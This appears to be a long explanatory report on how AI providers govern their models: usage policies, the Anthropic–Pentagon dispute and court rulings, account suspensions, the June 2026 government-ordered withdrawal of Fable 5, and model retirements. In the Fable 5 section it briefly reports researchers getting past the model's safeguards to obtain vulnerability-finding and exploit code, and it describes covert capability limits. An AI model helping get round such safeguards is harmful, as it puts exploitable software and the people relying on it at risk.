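OpenAI used to require developers to register the applications they were building, which it then reviewed. Until October 2022, developers had to wait for approval. On November 9, 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI dropped the registration requirement and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring instead. If it had kept the register up to date, it would now have something close to a list of the products that depend on its models.

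OpenAI still requires approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for intermediaries that give other people direct access to its models. A company that builds a model into its own product doesn't need approval as an intermediary, so the triage vendor could start without telling OpenAI what its software does. Anthropic screens access to its Mythos models, and customers who want looser safeguards for cybersecurity or biology work have to apply.

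Other users agree to the usage policy and start work. Anthropic's rules cover anyone who submits inputs, including a nurse who uses Claude inside another company's product and has probably never read the rules.

Real-time classifiers may block some outputs, although Anthropic notes that a block isn't proof of a violation. The classifiers can detect a request for malware, but they can't detect whether a person reviewed the output, because the text doesn't show it.

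If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their account. How thoroughly staff can investigate depends on which records the customer's data terms allow Anthropic to keep.

Customers of both companies can appeal. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). There was about one appeal for every 29 bans, and roughly one appeal in nine succeeded. The low number of appeals might mean that most bans were right, or that most people opened another account.

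These figures count accounts closed for any reason, including breaches of Anthropic's other terms and use from unsupported countries. They exclude warnings and temporary limits. Banning a spammer with a thousand accounts would add a thousand to the total, but banning the triage vendor would add only one, even though it serves forty hospital groups. The totals show that Anthropic enforces its rules on a large scale, but not whether it has ever closed an account because nobody reviewed a medical recommendation.

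### Did the nurse check?

Suppose two hospitals use the same triage software. At the first, a nurse sees each ranking and can change it before it affects the queue. At the second, the software moves the patient immediately and the nurse finds out later. Only the first hospital meets Anthropic's condition, but both send the model the same prompt and get the same answer.

Timing might sometimes give a provider evidence of a breach, but the provider can't confirm from requests that somebody reviewed an answer. If the software reports back to the model that it moved the patient a fifth of a second after receiving the ranking, no nurse had time to read it. A delay of two minutes is inconclusive, because the nurse might have been reviewing the ranking or the hospital's network might have been slow.

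The hospital's own records can help show whether a nurse reviewed each ranking. The software can log who opened the ranking, how long they looked at it and whether they changed it, and the rota shows whether that person was a qualified nurse. A log of 300 approvals in one shift, each taking two seconds and none changing anything, would suggest that the nurse was approving rankings without reviewing them. An inspector could also insert obviously wrong rankings during a training exercise and count how many the nurses corrected. Disclosure is easier to check because an inspector can read the notice that patients get.

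Anthropic could require vendors to build such a log and show samples to an auditor. Its current policy requires the review but doesn't specify how a customer should prove it happened.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The biggest dispute over a usage policy so far concerned two clauses that Anthropic couldn't check or technically enforce. Its terms for the Department of War already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department had not treated these limits as a security risk. While they were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

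In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform, and the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic argued that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the department switch to another supplier if it preferred to.

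The department argued that no contractor should have a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, who led its negotiations, said Anthropic told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation, based on media reports in the court record, as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

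Outside the government, Thayer (2026) defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. This argument is serious because a commander can't rely on a tool if its maker might dispute what the contract permits during an operation.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

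Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on March 3. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

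Defence contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Claude, and more than a hundred enterprise customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they remained in effect.

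### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two procurement laws, and challenges under them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in her case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found that Anthropic was not one. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque, so its only reason specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company. Lin said the department could still choose another supplier.

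The appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered a broader 2018 law. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court had refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology in wartime. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer warned that Anthropic might add new red lines, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that didn't trust the company could simply stop buying from it.

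On September 25, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive. It accepted that Anthropic had good intentions. Anthropic had said that it has no remote kill switch, but the majority noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

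Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception or subversion, which would not cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and Lin's ruling has set aside the other designation.

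### A customer that can retaliate

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department as Anthropic's talks collapsed. Its red lines covered much the same subjects, but it accepted use for "all lawful purposes", and its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons rely heavily on existing law and the department's own policies. Anthropic wanted its limits to apply even to lawful uses. OpenAI also kept its classifiers and security-cleared staff in place, while Anthropic had only the contract to enforce its limits.

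OpenAI's November policy requires the company's approval for national security uses and forbids mass domestic surveillance. It also requires human judgment and accountability in decisions about the use of force. If the department decided one of these rules blocked a lawful operation, OpenAI could face the same choice as Anthropic. Henderson argued that whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

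A provider's main power over such a customer is to refuse to sign. Anthropic refused and kept both clauses, but the department's response reached well beyond their contract. A hospital group that disliked a clause could switch providers, but it couldn't frighten Anthropic's other customers. If the appeals court's ruling stands, other US providers will have to consider that they could be excluded for restricting military use.

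The government's power was also limited because it still wanted to use Anthropic's models. In April, while the designation was in dispute, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. A provider with a less capable model might not have had that protection.

The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" because looking into every use by every prime contractor would have been slow, costly and uncertain. A usage policy can't reliably govern uses that the customer can't readily list.

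### Blame or behaviour

A sceptic would say that usage policies mainly protect the provider. Anthropic's policy makes the qualified reviewer responsible for whatever the hospital delivers or decides. If a patient dies after a bad ranking, Anthropic can cite that clause and the vendor can blame the hospital, even if neither company checked that a nurse looked at the screen.

The rules may still change behaviour through people the provider never deals with. Shortly after OpenAI revised its policy in October 2025, the law firm Baker Donelson published *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, which set out the changes for organisations that deploy AI. A hospital's lawyers might read such advice and insist that the vendor's software wait for a nurse to confirm. An insurer could ask about human review before covering the hospital, and an auditor could ask to see the logs. These effects are plausible, but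 a law firm's article is only weak evidence that practice on hospital wards changes.

The Pentagon dispute is better evidence that the wording matters. The department could have broken the two clauses with little risk of discovery, but it spent months trying to remove them. Large organisations have lawyers and contractors who take written terms seriously, even when the provider can't check compliance. A small clinic without a compliance officer may just click "accept", so the wording probably matters little there.

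Anthropic's November policy change could be used to test this. Auditors could choose hospitals and insurers whose vendors use Claude and measure how often staff opened and corrected recommendations before they took effect, in October 2026 and again six months later. They would compare these organisations with similar ones that use a model whose rules did not change over that period, so OpenAI's customers could not be included. If reviews became more common only among organisations using Claude, the new clause would have changed how people work as well as whom they can blame for errors.

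## Cutting off a customer's access

A provider that catches a customer breaking its usage policy can stop serving that customer. Unlike a rule requiring human review, this doesn't depend on the customer's cooperation, because the provider or its cloud partner controls the machines that run a hosted model. But the provider may not know what else will stop working when it cuts off access.

### What a provider can switch off

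The provider's servers check the API key in each request before they run the model. If the provider has disabled the key, the customer's software gets an error message instead of an answer. What happens next depends on what its programmers planned for. Triage software, for example, might try another model, prompt the nurse to sort patients by hand, or freeze.

| What the provider cuts off | What it has to know | What the triage vendor loses |
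|---|---|---|
| One key | Which key the offending requests used | One hospital group, if the vendor gives each its own key |
| An account | Which account broke the rules | All forty hospital groups |
| Customers from certain countries | Where they are, or who owns them | Everything, if the vendor's owner is in such a country |
| One model, for everyone | The model's name | The rankings, unless the software can use another model |

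A provider can withdraw a model from all users without knowing who they are, but to cut off just one hospital group, it has to distinguish that group's requests from those of thirty-nine others.

Contracts allow all of this, often at short notice. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI may suspend a customer if the law requires it, the customer breaks the rules, or a security emergency calls for it. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, but may act without warning where necessary. Ending the contract over a breach takes longer, because the customer has 30 days after written notice to fix the breach.

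ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right* quotes Anthropic's June 2025 terms, which also allow Anthropic to suspend a customer if serving that customer becomes materially more expensive or if one of Anthropic's own suppliers cuts Anthropic off. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences. OpenAI generally excludes lost profits and caps its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A vendor that pays OpenAI $300,000 a year could therefore usually recover no more than that, even if it lost all its hospital contracts.

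When an intermediary holds the account, the provider may have to act through it. Amazon runs Claude on Bedrock, so Anthropic would need Amazon's help to cut off one Bedrock customer. Anthropic could close a router's account alone, but that would cut off every customer who reaches Claude through that account. In some resale arrangements, the customer still has a contract with the provider. US agencies can order Claude through a reseller called Carahsoft, but Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for these orders are an agreement between Anthropic and the agency.

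### Misuse, competition and ownership

Most cut-offs are bans for misuse, and providers sometimes ban the wrong people. Tom's Hardware reported that Belo, an Argentine start-up, lost access to Claude on more than 60 accounts after what it described as a vague notice of a policy violation. OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake because of a software bug, according to *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*. Users wrote on OpenAI's forum that the suspensions had broken products their own customers relied on. Forum posts are weak evidence, and OpenAI didn't say how many accounts were affected, but the users' claim is plausible because an automated ban takes effect before anyone checks which products depend on the account.

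In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude for competitive reasons. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, which makes AI software for programmers, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had broken no safety rule. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained publicly that it got less than five days' notice. Windsurf kept some access by buying capacity from other companies that host Claude. OpenAI's purchase later fell through.

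In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by entities in places where it doesn't sell, such as China. It already refused customers located in those places, but Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies from there continued to use its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. To enforce the new rule, Anthropic has to trace shareholders through company registers, because API keys and IP addresses don't show who owns a company. It also can't enforce the rule against a subsidiary that uses Claude through another company's software unless the software's vendor also checks who owns its customers.

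### Why Fable 5 disappeared on June 12

The US government ordered the largest cut-off so far. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. It received an export control order from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which describes a copy that Bloomberg saw. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

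The reason, which emerged later, was that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same. US officials were more concerned, and one told Axios that the government didn't regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar that Mythos had set (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

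The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Mattson, who runs the identity security firm SecureAuth, as saying that a complete shutdown was the only way to comply "because we don't actually know who's using a model". A login is weak evidence of nationality, and a request through a vendor's account may include no information about the user.

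The suspension took effect within hours. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces a notice that Anthropic posted about three and a half hours after the order arrived. GitHub removed Fable 5 from every version of Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day (GitHub, 2026). Netlify, a web hosting company that passes requests to AI models, did not acknowledge until about eleven hours after the order that its customers' Fable requests were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

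Anthropic restored access to the models in stages. On June 26, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos already had a short list of approved users, so Anthropic could restore access customer by customer. Fable was on general sale, and Lutnick didn't mention it in the exemption.

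The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own products on July 1, nearly nineteen days after its withdrawal. Customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds waited longer. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. DW reports that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively.

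Governments may use this power again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Under the theory behind the June order, answering a foreigner's request counts as an export, even if the model never leaves a US data centre. If courts accepted that, Commerce could stop a US provider from serving a British hospital even if neither had done anything wrong.

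### What customers lost

Some customers switched models and carried on. Anthropic's other models remained available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the obvious substitute. Cosmic, which builds Claude into its website management software, warns in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that work its system rerouted to Opus 4.8 would stay there after Fable's return unless customers switched it back. A short cut-off can therefore change a product for months if customers forget to switch back.

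Switching to another model didn't always work. A development workflow used by a writer at ServeTheHome, a computer hardware site, stopped "in its tracks" because the older Opus models were much less accurate at it. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was still testing.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada, sued the US government on June 23. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)), and its complaint describes Fable 5 as "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). This wording probably overstates how much Legion depended on Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days when it became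 unavailable. A company can reorganise its work around a new model very quickly, but a company seeking an injunction also has to argue that it can't wait.

British MP Al Carns said that UK hospitals had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. This is the claim most relevant to critical services, but it is also among the least certain, because the article doesn't name a hospital or describe what any of them used the model for. Carns could have been referring to a doctor trying Fable for writing letters or to an emergency department using it.

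Customers also may not have known which of their systems relied on the suspended models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, suggests looking for indirect integrations, alternative model names and fallback settings that might still point to Fable. Some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a company could have started using Fable without deciding to. The firm also advises clients to check whether internal policies, promises to customers or sector rules require a review before they switch to a substitute. That is sensible for customers who can wait a week, as a bank might, but it doesn't help users who need a working system immediately, such as a nurse whose screen has stopped updating.

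The June withdrawal showed that a provider can remove a model worldwide in an evening, and that the companies between the provider and its users will mostly pass the cut-off on. But it was a mild test. The model had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have built anything critical on it, and those that had could usually return to the model they had used the week before. Withdrawing every Claude model, or one that hospitals had relied on for two years, might be much more disruptive.

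### Why dependence weakens the threat

Suppose the provider discovers that one of the triage vendor's forty hospital groups lets the software reorder the queue before a nurse has seen the ranking. This breaks the usage policy. The provider warns the vendor, which replies that a fix will take six months. The provider can close the account to protect patients, but then all forty hospital groups lose their triage software at once. Some of them haven't practised the paper procedure for years, so their patients could wait too long.

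The vendor can work this out too. Suppose the fix costs $200,000 and losing the model would cost the vendor $4 million. If it cares only about money, it should make the fix when it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 5%. If more hospitals come to rely on the software, so that losing the model would cost $10 million, a chance above 2% is enough. But a cut-off would then also do far more harm, and if the vendor therefore puts the chance at 1%, it won't make the fix.

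A customer that can easily switch models also has little reason to fear losing access. If the vendor can move to another company's model in an afternoon, closing its account does no harm, but it doesn't punish the vendor, and the unchecked rankings continue on the new model. Cutting off access works best against customers that would lose money but whose loss of access wouldn't endanger anyone, such as a marketing agency that has built its business around one model.

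This assumes that the provider knows about the hospitals. If it doesn't, the threat is still credible, because the provider might close the account as readily as a spammer's without realizing the harm. Honest vendors therefore have a good reason to tell the provider how critical their software is, though dishonest ones have a reason to exaggerate.

A customer that depends on a provider's model is also less able to make credible threats against the provider. The US military was reportedly still using Claude to process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran (Fortune, 2026) while the Pentagon was labelling Anthropic, Claude's maker, a supply chain risk.

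Each cut-off also gives other customers a reason to make themselves harder to cut off. After the June cut-off, politicians in several European countries called for models that no foreign government could switch off. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the episode a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. Ashish Nagar, who runs the customer service company LevelAI, told Willing that businesses shouldn't depend on a public model provider for critical work, though his company would benefit if they agreed. If organisations with critical systems follow that advice by running their own models, providers will no longer be able to cut them off.

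### Staged suspension, escrow and continuity terms

Providers could make cut-off more usable by doing it in stages. In the triage case, the provider might first tell the vendor to notify all forty hospital groups. After two weeks, it would block the vendor from adding new ones. After four weeks, it would reject any request that included the tool for reordering the queue, so the software could still rank patients but a nurse would have to move them. The provider would set a date for closing the account only after taking these steps.

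The third step closely matches the offence, but a vendor could get around it by having its own code read the ranking and reorder the queue. That would be deliberate evasion, which is harder to excuse than being slow to fix the problem.

OpenAI's agreement already contains parts of this approach. If an end user breaks the rules, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that user, and may suspend the user itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. In a security emergency, OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to keep a suspension narrow and to restore access quickly once the customer fixes the problem.

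A provider could also move a suspended customer to a weaker model. Anthropic does something similar with individual requests, sending those that Fable's classifiers block to Opus 4.8. Switching a customer's model suits a chatbot better than medical triage software, because the weaker model may not have been tested to see whether it ranks patients safely.

Cutting off access in stages is a poor response to an attack, because four weeks' warning gives a thief four more weeks to use the stolen access. The provider therefore needs to judge whether it is dealing with an attacker or a customer that depends on the service before it decides how quickly to act. If a hospital's credentials are stolen, it may be dealing with both. If the hospital uses separate keys, the provider could disable the stolen one immediately and leave the triage software running on another.

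**Escrow.** Buyers of ordinary software sometimes have the supplier deposit its source code with a third party, who releases it if the supplier goes out of business. For a closed model, the deposit would be the encrypted weights. After a withdrawal, an escrow company could run them for a listed set of hospitals for, say, 90 days, on sealed hardware like the kind providers install at customers' sites. This could protect hospitals from a provider's bankruptcy or a commercial dispute. Keeping the machines ready would be expensive, and every extra copy of the weights would be another target for thieves. Escrow also wouldn't have helped in June, since the government could have given the escrow company the same order.

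Continuity terms would be much less burdensome. The provider would promise longer notice before suspending a registered critical system, except in emergencies or under a legal order. In return, the customer would describe the system, name a contact who can be reached at night, and practise working without the model twice a year. The provider would get a list of critical uses that it can't compile from traffic. The practice would also make its threat of suspension believable again, because it could more readily suspend a hospital that can manage for a night without the model. Attackers might register too to get the longer notice, so the provider would have to verify that each registered hospital or other critical service exists.

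Anthropic could learn a good deal from the June shutdown without carrying out another. For customers who buy directly, its usage records should show which accounts moved to Opus 4.8 within minutes, which took days, and which stopped sending requests. It could ask the customers in the last group what had stopped working, then check whether anyone at Anthropic could have predicted their answers.

A drill with an older model would be a harder test. Vendors that volunteered would lose access to the model for an hour on a known date, with extra staff on duty, and hospitals would record whether patients waited longer. If nearly all of them coped, providers could suspend critical customers more freely than the triage example implies. If wards struggled even with warning, a provider that threatened to cut them off without notice either wouldn't intend to do it or wouldn't understand the harm it could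 cause.

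## Version changes and retirements

Providers regularly retire old model versions, which makes them unavailable to all customers. Customers usually get some notice, unlike in June, but the provider picks the date, and every system that uses the model has to change.

### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", that a developer can name in its requests. If the triage vendor pins its software to a snapshot, it can test the software once and expect the same model next month.

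An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a different version. According to Google's changelog, "gemini-flash-latest" moved to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Any product that used the alias got a new model each time, even if its makers hadn't changed the code.

Customers can't always tell which kind of name they have. In a forum post titled *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, a customer whose settings hadn't changed since April reported less consistent results and asked whether Google could swap the model behind a "-preview" name. Google had done so at least once, in March, when it shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and pointed the old name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

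### Changes that reach pinned customers

Even if a snapshot keeps the model unchanged, its answers can still change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible causes, including the choice of chips, the software that runs on them, and routing errors like those Anthropic reported in 2025, which sent requests to misconfigured servers.

Outsiders can detect some of these changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that requests a single token every hour and records the probabilities the model assigned. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests a change. Over four months, the test found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models. One hosting company replied that it makes changes regularly but couldn't share details. The test works only where an API reveals these probabilities, so it can't show how often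 closed models change.

Providers can also change a model's safety filters without changing its name. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then loosened the filter in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks, where a less capable model answers instead, by about 85% in testing. If the triage vendor had tested its software on Fable 5 in July, the fallback, an Opus model, might have produced many of the rankings. Fable 5 would have produced more of them after the update, so the July results would no longer have described the product.

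### One request, another model

Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, and can trigger a fallback to another model. They currently send many blocked biology requests to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Claude's apps do this by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered.

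Unless API customers turn on fallback, a blocked request returns a refusal, which Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes as "a normal response, not an error". The refusal's text may be empty, so triage software that checks only for errors could show the nurse a blank ranking. With fallback on, the response names the model that answered, but the hospital sees the name only if the vendor's software displays or logs it. Later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute model for about an hour.

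Anthropic also made a change that customers couldn't see. At launch, it deliberately weakened Fable 5's answers to some requests about developing advanced AI. A customer who logged the model's name with every answer would not have detected this, because the name stayed the same. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company disclosed the limits in a paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a backlash, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible.

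### How much notice customers get

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised ones, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and lists the earliest date each current model could be retired. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that Google publishes the earliest shutdown dates for its generally available Gemini models and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews.

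Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement dates. AWS's *Model lifecycle* specifies six months' notice for most models launched since September 7, 2026, and 45 days for the rest.

| Service | Usual minimum notice | Example | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 6 months | GPT-5, due December 11, 2026, after 183 days | They fail, unless the customer has arranged dedicated capacity |
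| Anthropic's API | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5, November 30, 2026, after 61 days | They fail |
| Google's Gemini API | An earliest date, set in advance | Gemini 2.5 Pro, December 1, 2026, after 29 days | Google sends them to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months or 45 days | Amazon's Nova Premier, due September 14, 2026, under older rules that promised 6 months | They fail, unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider |

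These promises aren't completely firm. OpenAI's list shows GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shutting down on January 14, 2027, three months after notice on October 14. The list includes no explanation for giving less than six months' notice.

On September 18, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would continue until further notice. Six weeks later, it announced that it would retire two of them, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Google's changelog gave no advance notice of Gemini 3.7 Flash's deprecation. Google deprecated that model on October 8, eight weeks after releasing it, and was already routing its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

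Automatic routing can keep software running, which is probably what the maker of a chatbot wants. Software may still break, though, because the models that replaced Gemini 2.5 handle tool calls and some settings differently. Routing is riskier for triage, because a rerouted request may return a plausible ranking from a model that nobody has tested for the job. If the request failed instead, the nurse would know to sort patients by hand.

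During a model's notice period on Bedrock, a customer who hasn't used the model for 15 days may lose access to it. A flood-warning system that calls the model only in heavy rain could lose access during a dry spell.

### What the customer has to retest

When its snapshot ends, the triage vendor should run past cases through the old and new models and compare the rankings. It also has to check that the new model's answers still fit the template the vendor's software expects, that the model still pages a doctor in the right cases, and that it doesn't refuse harmless notes. OpenAI recommends comparing speed and cost as well. Some old settings may no longer work. For example, Anthropic's October API version rejects any request that sets "temperature", which controls how random the answers are.

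*Prompt Migration* (2025) sets out a procedure for moving prompts to a new model: run the tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, repeat until everything passes, and then check the existing workload. Tursio, the company that developed the procedure, needed a couple of months for its first migration, about as long as Anthropic's notice period for retiring a model. Once it had the procedure, it needed a couple of weeks.

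Customers who fine-tuned a model on OpenAI's service have more work to do when the base model is retired, because their fine-tuned version shuts down with it. After January 6, 2027, they also won't be able to train a replacement through the self-serve platform.

These tests are still necessary when a new version has a better average score. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points, but the new model was reliably better on 17% of the questions and reliably worse on 6%. Every upgrade they tested brought both gains and losses on every benchmark.

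Some of the losses were in formatting. The instruction-following score fell 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol under strict marking, but only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in layout. A reader might not mind these differences, but software that expects an exact layout could stop working.

More elaborate prompts may be more fragile when the model version changes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that grade search results and found that, in nearly all model families, a prompt with a detailed rubric lost more of its correct grades between versions than a simpler prompt did.

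*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two studies of such shifts. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT and found large changes on several tasks. A 2026 study tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

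A single failure is weaker evidence of a change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and takes this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. But models give varying answers to the same prompt, so the failure could have been chance. Xu and Wu asked each question 50 times for this reason.

Providers' own checks can miss problems too. Xu and Wu cite OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who publicly admitted that before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, the team had focused on average and median usage and missed cases where long-tail usage was much higher. A provider that judges an update by its typical customers could overlook an unusual one, such as an ambulance service.

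### Most developers move late

Kim searched GitHub for code changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and matched 5,139 of them to official announcements. Where the old model had shut down by the time of the study, about 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date. Two coders checked a sample of these late changes and classed only 40% as repairs to live software, so not all of the applications had broken. Public code includes many hobby projects, so the share of late changes may be lower in hospitals.

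In one application, the code that handled errors hid the failure, and a dog-breed identifier answered "Golden Retriever" to everything.

Kim concludes that longer notice helps. With 60 days' notice, 89% of developers' moves away from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 13% of moves away from OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. But leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have made developers plan ahead. In four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice, 59% to 97% of moves were still late. A year's notice may work much better than 60 days, but six months may not be enough.

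Retirement notices may not reach the people who need them. OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are actively using a model, but Kim points out that the account may belong to a contractor who has left. Anthropic tells customers on cloud platforms to check the retirement dates for their platform instead of relying on an email. OpenAI also publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can read, so a vendor could set up its own automatic alerts.

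End customers depend on the integrator to pass the warning on. Before Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 retired in June, Make, which sells tools for automating office work, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using those models would fail.

### Who is still on the old version

A provider can therefore change thousands of products in a day without knowing which matter most. It has little commercial reason to find out, since only 8% of the migrations Kim studied were to another provider.

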